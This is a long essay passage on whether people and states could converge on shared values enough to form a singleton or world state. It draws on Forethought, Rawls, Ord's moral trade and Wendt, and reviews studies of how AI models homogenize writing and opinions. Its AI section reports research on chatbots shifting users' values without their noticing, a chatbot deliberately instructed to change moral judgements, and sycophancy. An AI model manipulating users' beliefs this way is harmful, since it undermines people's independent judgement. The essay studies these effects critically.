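Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay, ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. This motivation is a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. A man who fights racism lacks this motivation if he would not change course after learning that something else mattered more.

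The members of a singleton could act together on shared values even if those values were mistaken or covered only global decisions. But a single well-armed state that rejected those values could prevent the singleton from forming.

#### Agreement on useful things

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Forethought says this is because such goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases. Once technology has made health and wealth plentiful, the two will start to want different things. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might become a state of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

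This is a serious problem for anyone hoping for a nearly ideal future, but less serious for the formation of a singleton, which might need agreement only on useful things such as preventing wars and pandemics. A singleton could form while health and security were still scarce, and its institutions might survive later disagreements about bliss. But territory, money and weapons are also useful for almost any purpose, and agreeing on their value can set people against each other, as it did when Francis and Charles both wanted Milan.

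#### Pressure to conform

People who express unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate with others, so apparent agreement may be poor evidence of what people would conclude if they thought freely. This is a serious problem if they must agree on correct values, but less so if they only need to share the same ones, because people often come to believe what they have long had to profess. The convergence route faces a harder problem if the pressure comes from a dominant power, because the agreement then results from that power's position and may not outlast it.

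#### Little reflection so far

Forethought argues that agreement today is weak evidence of agreement after long reflection. It compares this to two people walking from the same spot, who are still close together after ten metres whichever way each went, but far apart after a hundred miles if their directions differ even slightly. People may also change themselves during that reflection, and those who choose to stay human could come to value very different things from those who become "post-human" or copy their minds into computers.

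This objection applies fully to a singleton, because people who drift apart no longer share values, whether or not anyone was right to begin with. A singleton based on unexamined agreement would even have a reason to discourage reflection.

#### Advisers that people do not follow

Better AI advice would help only people who wanted to act on it, and Forethought doubts that many would. Politicians usually appoint advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. People could choose AI advisers in the same way. Similarly, someone who suspects that years of ethical reflection would leave them unable to justify favouring their partner over a stranger would probably still buy their partner a birthday present.

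The same reluctance would hamper the formation of a singleton. A government might accept that an impartial adviser would tell it to share its wealth or disarm, but still ask for advice on how to stay ahead of its rivals.

#### True morality may not move people

If moral realism is true, better reasoners should tend towards the same moral beliefs. But Forethought expects the correct moral view to strike most people as strange or even alien, so there could be a large gap between what morality requires and what people want to do. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs are motivating in themselves. Internalists think they are, in which case people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it, in which case everybody could accept the truth and ignore it.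 Charity may illustrate both, since some people would prefer not to hear about their obligations to give, and others accept them but give nothing.

A singleton could be based on familiar parts of morality, such as the wrongness of mass killing, so it matters less that the rest might be alien. But accepting a moral principle still does not guarantee acting on it. Nearly every state has accepted the United Nations Charter's ban on aggressive war, and some have since invaded their neighbours.

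#### Free parameters

If there are no moral truths independent of what people think, there is no outside standard for everyone to converge on. A subjectivist, who thinks that what is right depends on a person's own attitudes, can still say that each of us should follow the preferences we would have after ideal reflection. But people also differ over what ideal reflection is. They may disagree about how much weight to give their first intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to let reflection change their original views. Insisting that one method is objectively correct would bring back the kind of objective standard that subjectivists distrust.

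Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term "free parameters" for choices that neither facts nor logic can settle. They imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians and want to produce as much happiness as possible. The two still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. These questions have an enormous number of possible answers, and human preferences are too vague to lead everybody to the same one.

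Most of this disagreement would not matter to a singleton, which could control nuclear weapons without a theory of the best possible brain. But some free parameters do affect world decisions, including how to weigh freedom against security, how much risk to accept, and how much more the interests of compatriots count than those of foreigners. Two governments that agreed on every fact could still disagree about how much to favor their compatriots, and this would influence whether either put its army under joint command.

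### Whether anything pulls views together

Two simple models illustrate the dispute, using invented numbers rather than estimates of how people reason. In both, a moral view is a point on a line, and everyone starts at the same point. In the first model, each round of reflection moves each person one unit left or right at random, independently of everyone else. Each step has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent steps add, so after n rounds the variance is n and the typical distance from the starting point is √n.

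In the second model, a pull towards a common point also moves everyone a fixed fraction of the way there before each random step. With a pull of 10%, the variance v settles where v = 0.9²v + 1. This gives v = 1/0.19, or about 5.3, and a typical distance of about 2.3, however long people go on reflecting.

| Rounds of reflection | No pull | Pull of 1% | Pull of 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
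| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 7.1 | 2.3 |

A weak pull makes almost no detectable difference after ten rounds, when people are drifting apart with or without it, but it makes a fourteenfold difference after ten thousand. If humanity has only begun to reflect, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, then neither present agreement nor present divergence is good evidence about the long run.

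Huemer thinks moral truth pulls people's values toward it, through reformers who understand it a little better than others. Forethought mentions two ways this pull might work. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for its rivals, or good experiences might incline people who have them to believe that they are good. Anti-realists can also believe in a pull, since humans share a biology and large societies face similar problems of cooperation. But if each culture's values are pulled toward a different point, the differences between cultures will remain however long people reflect.

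The agreement needed for a singleton could also come from people being drawn towards one another. Suppose that 100 people each move 10% of the way towards the group's current average before every step. They stay within about 2.3 units of that average, but the average itself typically wanders about 10 units over 10,000 rounds. The group would stay together without getting any closer to the truth. Discussion might have this effect, but only among people who talk to each other and give weight to what they hear.

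Moorhouse and MacAskill think it fairly implausible that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. They expect either that something in the world pulls all reasoners towards the same view or that hardly anyone converges at all, because common human preferences are too weak to guide everyone to the same very narrow target. The target for a singleton is much wider, so those preferences might be strong enough to guide people to it.

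### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

The political philosopher John Rawls doubted that free people would ever come to share one view of life, even if they reasoned well. He called the obstacles the "burdens of judgment". The evidence on many questions is complex and conflicting, and people who agree about which considerations matter can still weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's judgements depend partly on their different life experiences. According to *Burdens of judgment* (2015), Rawls meant these burdens to explain why reasonable people keep disagreeing. They allow that there may be a truth to find. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* reports the philosopher Charles Larmore's view that they let Rawls defend liberal politics without relying on scepticism or any other controversial philosophy.

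According to *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, Rawls held that a society could unite around one comprehensive doctrine, meaning a whole religious, philosophical or moral outlook, only if the state used oppressive power to suppress the others. This bears directly on premise 4. If he was right, people could not all freely come to share one outlook, and we would have reason to suspect coercion in a world where everyone professed the same one.

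The best reply for a defender of convergence is that these burdens fall on people with short lives and incomplete evidence, and that better information and much longer discussion would lighten some of them. Reasonable people also once disagreed about slavery, and that disagreement has largely ended without every society adopting the same religion or philosophy. This reply is strongest where people disagree because they lack evidence or time, and weakest where they weigh the same considerations differently, because those weights may be among the free parameters that no further evidence can settle.

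Rawls did not think that a society needed a shared outlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* presents his political theory as an account of how citizens might stay united despite the different worldviews that free institutions allow. His answer was an "overlapping consensus", in which citizens accept the same basic political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. For example, a Catholic and an atheist might both support freedom of conscience, the Catholic because faith must be voluntary and the atheist because the state should not judge beliefs.

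This is close to what premise 2 requires, but critics have asked why the burdens of judgment would not divide people over justice as well as religion. Rawls also did not extend the idea to a world state. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he agreed with Kant that a world government would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

### Trading without agreeing

People may not even need to agree on principles if they can bargain. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria agrees to donate 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice, and both think the trade makes the world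 better, even though neither has changed their moral views.

Moral trade can also work between opponents. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out, so both would do better to give the money to a poverty charity they both support. If each instead thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each thinks the two donations together do as much good as $500 to their own campaign alone. Trading would give the charity $2,000, so both should trade if they think a dollar to the charity does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. Two governments that fund opposite sides of a foreign civil war could in principle make the same bargain.

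Ord's definition of moral trade also covers people whose values are alike but agent-relative, such as two people who each put their own family first. This makes moral trade useful when shared values fail to produce a common goal. A government might accept weapons inspections it considers pointless if another accepts limits on emissions in return. If states made enough bargains of this kind, they might set up an authority to enforce them, and so form a singleton by consent without coming to share values.

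Forethought considers trade a more realistic way to a very good future than universal agreement. In its example, most people want a pleasant life of a familiar kind, and a minority wants to maximize total happiness. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, which would give both nearly everything they wanted. Having more similar values can make a bargain harder. Two groups that both value worship but serve different gods may have little to offer each other, while either could easily trade with a group that mainly cares about nature.

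Lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to know that Paul is keeping his promise, which Ord calls factual trust. Monitoring helps with this, as does making cheaters forfeit money. She also has to know that Paul would not have given up meat anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Contracts do little to secure this second kind. For example, a government could start funding a militia just so that a rival would pay it to stop.

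Threats are worse, because they can leave the victim with less than if no bargaining had taken place. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless people who do care hand over their money. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding this flaw in one method of bargaining between moral views, which makes a randomly chosen person dictator if talks fail. Suppose that 1% of people would choose to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The 1% chance of hell would then cancel out the value of a guaranteed heaven, so the other 99% might give up almost everything to avoid it. Laws against such threats might solve the problem, but Forethought doubts that every group would accept them or that they would last.

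## Whether AI systems make beliefs and values more alike

AI might change values themselves, whereas governments that bargain can keep the values they started with. Hundreds of millions of people use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write, settle arguments and make decisions. Most of them rely on a few companies. This could lead to homogenization, in which outputs, expressions or beliefs become more alike because they draw on a common source.

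For AI systems to make societies' values converge, the models would have to resemble one another, users would have to become more like the models, and that change would have to extend to users' values and last. Researchers have good evidence that models are alike, some evidence that they influence what users write, and very little evidence that they lastingly change anyone's values.

### How alike the models are

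In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 language models answer each of 100 real requests 50 times. The requests had no single right answer, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They compared the answers using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity between two texts is near 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

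When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, were about as similar to those from OpenAI's GPT-4o, an American model (0.81), as to those from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba (0.82). Asked to describe some slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

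These numbers overstate the sameness, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the sameness.

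Neither team put the requests to people for comparison, which makes the best-known example hard to interpret. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Most people might make the same comparison, in which case the models have only picked up a human habit. The answers about time were also among the least varied of those for the twelve topics they tried.

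Models' tendency to compare time to a river seems to come from the text they learn from. Companies first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and on judgements about which answers are better. Many researchers had blamed fine-tuning for the sameness. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by taking a model that had been through only the first stage and fine-tuning it on about a thousand examples. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor, and none of the thirty was about time, but the model still used one comparison for time more than any other. When they added an example that began "Time is a sandwich", the model did not copy it, and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

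Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and strengthen a preference but cannot introduce one. But they also found that five to seven copies of the implausible metaphor were enough to teach it to a model, which qualifies this conclusion. Because rival companies' models learn from overlapping text, they could therefore resemble each other without anyone planning it, but a developer who wanted a different result could probably get one.

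Studies that look directly at values, rather than at metaphors, tend to find a Western lean. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews several in which models' default answers came closest to the moral and cultural norms of the United States and of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Models also answer questions about Western countries more accurately, and the same question can get a culturally different answer in another language.

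Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, had GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini choose between two options in each of 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. One person, for example, was deciding whether to move to a city for fulfilment or stay in a small town for stability. The researchers sorted the values behind the options into four broad groups and measured how often the models chose each group over another. All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection in every forum.

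This measure shows which values the models favour, but not whether people would choose differently. The dilemmas also come from English-language forums, where leaving home for a better life may be an unusually popular idea. But a Chinese model and two American ones leaned the same way on everyday choices about work, friendship and family, so people who consult different models on such matters may be getting much the same advice.

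### Whether users move towards the models

The clearest evidence of cultural influence concerns writing. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. Everyone wrote four short pieces, about a favourite food, a public figure, a festival or holiday, and a request for time off work. Sixty-five of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

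The suggestions supplied on average 53% of the characters in the Indians' pieces and 42% in the Americans', and the researchers conclude that the suggestions pulled Indian writing towards Western norms. They also report that Indians had to edit suggestions more often, in 63.5% of tasks compared with 59.4%, but with 144 Indian and 116 American tasks, that gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested it by comparing 100 computer-generated resamples of each group's tasks as if each were new data, which can make even a trivial gap look significant.

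Participants answered a questionnaire about their values only once, after they finished writing, so the experiment cannot show whether the suggestions changed those values. Indian and American participants differed on eight of the ten values the questionnaire measured.

People may also let a model soften their opinions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a model. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all. The other 27 used it heavily, and the share of their essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher than among people without a model. These heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else was with theirs.

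The random assignment does not cover this comparison, because participants chose how much to use the model. Those with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote and revised in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise the same first drafts. The students had made small changes in many different directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly went in one direction, even when instructed to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that America was not ready because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model's grammar edit changed this to a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

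A person can sign a neutral essay and still hold a firm view. If many people did this, the opinions people expressed in public would be more uniform than the ones they held in private, and a government that relied on this apparent agreement might meet unexpected opposition when it asked people to make a sacrifice.

#### How long the influence lasts

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured people's values before and after they talked to AI. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to others, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner would rather stay. 150 participants discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. After each dilemma, everyone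 wrote advice and rated their own values on a six-point scale.

Compared with reading, the conversations moved people towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers values such as power and achievement. The conversations took several minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time on the dilemma may explain some of the effect. By the end of the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with AI, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. The session typically took about half an hour, so the effect faded within minutes.

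The values of people who talked to AI shifted in roughly the same direction, but Rahman and colleagues could not detect that these people had become more alike in which values they put first. By the third dilemma, however, they differed less in how strongly they ranked some values above others. All the participants were American, so the study does not show whether similar conversations would make the values of different societies more alike.

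Influence can last longer when it is deliberate. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so in five-minute chats, and the changes lasted two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect. AI may also be more persuasive than people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But a good canvasser can get someone to donate once without changing their values.

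Even a brief effect could matter if people keep returning to the same models. Suppose that each conversation moves someone's values by 0.4 points and that a fraction r of their total shift remains when the next conversation begins. After many conversations, the total shift levels off at 0.4/(1 − r). This is about 0.44 points if a tenth remains, 0.8 if half remains, and 4 if nine-tenths remains. A 4-point shift would be enormous on a six-point scale and is probably more than any real person would undergo. How much of the shift remains between conversations therefore matters at least as much as the size of the first effect, and few experiments have followed people for long enough to measure it.

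### How a feedback loop could make agreement last

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop that could make AI's influence persist. Developers train models on what people write and prefer. The models repeat those views to users, who treat them as independent confirmation and become more confident. The users then express the views more strongly, and developers train the next models on what they write. The views that people and models expressed earlier therefore come back to them and count again as if they were new evidence.

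The mathematical version has one AI system and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means that they trust it as much as their own. If the AI becomes one unit more confident, each person becomes λ₂ units more confident. The AI's confidence then rises by another λ₁λ₂ units for each person, or (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units in total.

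If this number is below 1, the echo fades and new observations eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows with every round until it outweighs the new observations and leaves the group confident in a false answer. With 100 people, the number exceeds 1 if both weights are slightly above 0.1. Some questions about values may have no true answer, and on those the same loop could make permanent whichever view happened to be ahead early on.

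These numbers make lock-in look almost unavoidable for a chatbot with millions of users, but only because the model assumes that the AI adds up its users' confidence. If the AI averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the group would go wrong only if λ₂ exceeded 1, meaning that people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Their model also leaves out conversations between people, and nobody in it accounts for the AI learning from its users.

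They also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people who started with different opinions on a political or social question. These people repeatedly consulted an artificial authority that had read all their views. On each of four questions, the group's opinions ended up close together near one extreme. However, the same small language model played every person and the authority, so some of the agreement may reflect that model's tendencies.

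Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed about 840,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year, and measured the variety of concepts in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

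Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The messages also show what people used a chatbot for rather than what they believed, so someone could stop asking about religion and start asking for help with cover letters without changing their religion.

#### What people leave to the machine

Researchers can separate wording from ideas in computer code, because two programs can use the same names for things but solve a problem differently. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, between 2019 and mid-2026. His most striking example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Programmers already liked to use 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.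 By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used 42 at least once.

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, programs for the same contest became steadily more alike in details such as variable names and ways of loading data. Burtch found no comparable change in contestants' methods of solving the problem. However, the margin of error on one of his two measures is wide enough that methods could have converged as fast as these details. His other measure, which estimates how many independent directions the solutions cover, shows a clear difference between methods and details. Methods were somewhat more alike in contests with more AI-written code, but this link was about half as strong as the one between AI-written code and similar details.

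Burtch thinks people specify the choices they care about and leave the rest to the AI. For example, a contestant asks for a particular algorithm and accepts whatever seed comes with it. Burtch adds that people may also let the AI choose the method if they don't care about it or think the AI knows better.

If values work in the same way, AI is unlikely to change people's views on what they care about most, such as their religion or how to raise their children. It may have much more influence where they have no settled view, including on much of world policy. Few people have a considered opinion on how to verify a weapons ban or how quickly countries should share a new medical technology. Convergence on such questions could be quite useful to a singleton, but it might not last once people found out what they would have to give up under the policy.

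Institutions can delegate in this way too. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI-written reviews of the same papers, about 9,000 in all, submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. A detection program classed 21% of all the conference's reviews as AI-generated. The AI-written reviews gave scores about one point higher on average, and put less weight on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability. The reviewers who used AI may not have changed their minds about what makes research good, but the conference was partly applying different standards. If ministries handed their assessments to AI, government decisions could become more alike even if officials' values did not.

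### One source or several

AI could unite the world's opinions only if people everywhere used models with similar views. Models from different countries give similar answers about phone cases and careers, but differ more on politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues had a range of models describe well-known political figures. How favourably a model described them depended on where its developers were based and on the language of the question.

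Governments have started to set rules for models' values. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that undermines national unity. In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered United States federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. His order cites "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of an ideology that developers should keep out of these models.

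The Chinese rules govern what the public can use, while the American order covers only what the government buys. The order may also affect the public if companies find it cheaper to train one model for everyone. One model could satisfy both governments by declining to discuss subjects such as Taiwan, but the American government would be unlikely to consider a model neutral if it openly took China's side on them. Such rules could therefore make Chinese and American models more different on the questions that divide the two countries.

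Other countries are paying for their own models. Switzerland's public universities have trained one called Apertus from scratch, South Korea has funded teams of domestic companies to compete to build one, and Singapore's SEA-LION project adapts foreign models to Southeast Asian languages. The experiments by Fortier and colleagues suggest that adapting a foreign model may change less than its sponsors hope, because many of its preferences come from the first stage of training. An adapted model can therefore still lean towards American views on work and family when it produces text in the national language.

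Personalization could divide opinion much more finely. Developers have mostly trained models to give the answers people prefer on average, which is one reason the models give everyone similar answers. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of many sets of answers, and found that automatic scoring systems matched people's ratings less well where tastes differed. A model that adapted to each user would reduce this kind of sameness, but it might also agree with whatever the user already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization only replaces one echo chamber for everybody with a separate one for each person. Separate echo chambers would be bad for people's judgement, but they would also prevent convergence.

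#### How AI could unite blocs and divide the world

When people use different AI models, the effect on their views depends on the models' positions. In a made-up example, two blocs have three people each. Their views on some question lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and using AI moves each person halfway towards their model's position.

| | Views in bloc A | Views in bloc B | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---:|
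| Before using AI | 50, 60, 70 | 30, 40, 50 | 20 |
| One shared model, at 60 | 55, 60, 65 | 45, 50, 55 | 10 |
| Two models, at 70 and 30 | 60, 65, 70 | 30, 35, 40 | 30 |

In both cases, people within each bloc end up closer together. The gap between the blocs halves with one shared model but grows by half with two. With two models, the person in each bloc who used to agree with someone in the other no longer does.

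More generally, if AI moves the people in each of two blocs a fraction w of the way towards their bloc's model, the new gap between the blocs is (1 − w) times the old gap plus w times the distance between the models. The blocs therefore grow apart whenever their models are further apart than their people. On everyday matters the models seem similar, so AI might bring the blocs closer. On disputed borders, recent history or the merits of each system of government, state rules could easily push the models further apart than the two populations would otherwise be.

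This pattern would work against the convergence route, because people would come to agree about careers and friendship, where a singleton has little to decide, and disagree more about territory and authority, where it has a great deal to decide. It would also leave no one with moderate views, and moderates are the most likely to support a compromise. Strong mass-media messages have a similar effect in some versions of Axelrod's model.

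This outcome depends on people mostly using their own bloc's models. They may choose foreign models if those are better or cheaper, and many developers, including several Chinese ones, let anyone download and modify their models. A government that wanted to keep its citizens' views distinct would then have to restrict foreign models as well as regulate domestic ones.

### Consensus or control

Even if models from a few companies brought most of humanity to agree without threats, this might not satisfy premise 4, which requires convergence to happen by consent.

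People who would call the result a consensus can point out that users are free to refuse. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, participants accepted only about one suggestion in eight. Of the 55 people who could use a model for their essay on money and happiness, 12 would not let it write any of the text. Users can often get more varied answers by rewording their requests, which Schaeffer and colleagues found reliably increased variety. People also take many of their values from parents, teachers, priests and newspapers, and we don't usually call their agreement involuntary for that reason. A chatbot that gives reasons and answers objections may leave people more room to think than a sermon does, and AI advisers might help them reflect on what they were taught as children.

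One reason to call it control is that an influence is hard to refuse if you haven't noticed it. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of a chatbot did not predict how much it had changed their values. They also cite earlier research in which people wrote with the help of a model that favoured one side of a debate. Most participants didn't notice that the model influenced their opinions, and warning them about it did not help.

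Agreement is also weaker evidence of good reasons when it has a single source. A billion people reaching the same conclusion independently is strong evidence, but if they all asked the same model, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion. Newspapers and schools had many owners, who disagreed and could expose each other's mistakes. But an AI company can change what its model tells all its users in a single update, and a government may be able to order it to do so.

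Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why this could be objectionable even if the company behaved well. Pettit holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could not prevent it. People whose opinions a company could change at will would depend on its goodwill in a similar way, even if it never used that power. The remedy on this view is to give users ways to check and contest what the company does, such as outside inspection, competing models and a public record of changes.

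One possible test of a consensus produced by an AI model is whether the company that trains the model could have produced the opposite consensus just as easily. If the model convinces people with evidence and sound arguments, convincing them of the opposite should be harder, and they should be able to learn how they came to their view without giving it up. Their consensus can then fairly be called their own. If people would have followed the model in either direction, their agreement depends on how the company happened to train it. Any single decision-maker that resulted would be whoever trains the model, and the next update could change the values people share.

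## National identity and the demand for recognition

Contact, reasoning and AI might each unite people by making them more alike. Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that nationalism will help to unite the world, even though nationalists want their nation to stay distinct and govern itself. In his theory, nations struggle for recognition as subjects with standing of their own. He thinks only a world state can secure this recognition for all of them, and guesses that one will form within 100 to 200 years.

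### Why fear of war is not enough

A world state in Wendt's sense has a monopoly on legitimate organized violence. To form one, countries would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept a common procedure for making binding decisions about the use of force. They could keep their own cultures, economies, and even armies. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), Wendt said they could also keep control of taxation. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes control over taxation, so a world state that left taxation to its members would qualify only if it could overrule their tax policies.

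Weapons create part of the pressure towards a world state. Rival states have reason to invent better ones, and their neighbours must copy them or risk defeat, so war between equals becomes more destructive over time. Wendt builds here on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who compares states in the nuclear age to eggs because a determined attacker can easily break their shells. Thomas Hobbes thought people accept a government because without one even the weak can kill the strong. Nuclear missiles have made states almost as vulnerable as the people in Hobbes's argument.

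However, Wendt doesn't think fear would be enough. Nuclear powers can deter each other by threatening to retaliate, so, like the United States and the Soviet Union, they may prefer a stand-off to giving up sovereignty. And purely self-interested states would still face the assurance game, in which each is afraid to be the first to submit to a common authority. Wendt therefore needs to explain how states could come to identify with one another.

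### Uniting in order to stay different

Wendt's explanation comes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who thought that people need others to become full subjects. Nobody can be a teacher, for example, without students who treat them as one. Wendt distinguishes two kinds of recognition that people may want from others. "Thin" recognition is legal standing as an independent subject, which is the same for everyone who has it. "Thick" recognition is respect for whatever makes a person or group special, such as its virtue, great-power status or belief that God has chosen it.

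Two parties that recognize each other accept limits on how they may treat each other, and in that respect they become members of one group. Wendt's example is the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, in which European states accepted each other's sovereignty. They became separate legal subjects and also a society with common rules, which they were willing to defend against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire.

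A party might prefer to receive recognition without giving any. Wendt thinks such one-sided arrangements can last a long time but eventually fail. Holding people down takes a lot of resources once they resist, and Hegel argued that it is also unsatisfying. A master gets little from his slave's recognition because he does not value the slave's opinion. To get recognition worth having, he must first recognize the slave as an equal.

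This is quite different from value convergence. Two nations could unite so that a common authority would protect their separate religions, laws and ideas of a good life. They would still have to agree that other nations are equals and that nobody may attack them. Wendt's theory therefore needs convergence only on how nations should treat each other.

### From a system of states to a world state

Wendt describes five stages, each of which solves a problem left by the one before:

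1. **A system of states.** States do not recognize each other and feel free to kill or conquer. Strong states absorb weak ones, while equals wear each other out until they agree to mutual recognition.
2. **A society of states.** States accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars, for instance over territory. These wars become more costly, and people see less reason to die in them when nobody threatens their country's existence.
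3. **World society.** States settle their disputes peacefully, and recognition extends to one another's citizens. But if a revolution produces an aggressive government somewhere, no one has a duty to help its victims.
4. **Collective security.** States defend one another. Each remains sovereign, though, so any of them can leave and rearm.
5. **A world state.** States give up the right to use force on their own authority, and recognition becomes a duty that a common authority can enforce.

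These stages are logical steps rather than a timetable, and the world could skip some or slide back. Wendt explains the move from the third stage to the fourth with an example of three states, A, B and C. A and B are at peace and save money because they don't have to defend their shared border. If C threatens only B, A still has a reason to help, since C's victory would put an enemy on that border. States that see this and form lasting alliances should survive more often than those that don't.

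The last step is the hardest, because great powers already have most of what they want. Wendt acknowledges that they can restrict immigration, treat weaker states as they please and refuse binding commitments. He expects small states and individuals to keep demanding enforceable recognition, and to become more dangerous as destructive weapons spread. Smaller powers might also unite into new great powers. He thinks a rational great power would eventually accept a common law rather than face these threats.

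Wendt's 2015 talk adds a moral reason for the last step. He assumes that liberal democracy will have spread everywhere by then, and argues that its principles conflict with national sovereignty. He imagines the American army clearing a gang out of a neighbourhood in Cleveland and killing hundreds of bystanders. Americans would not tolerate this, yet the Iraqis whose relatives died in the American invasion had no way to hold anyone to account. He also argues that liberals who support free movement within a country have no good reason to deny it to people born on the other side of a border.

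This makes the theory depend more on premise 1, since everyone would first have to accept liberal democracy. In 2003 Wendt had left open whether democracy was necessary. Democracies have also long lived with the contradiction between liberal principles and border controls, and voters who notice it may decide to keep the controls and limit the principles to fellow citizens.

### How peaceful Wendt's route is

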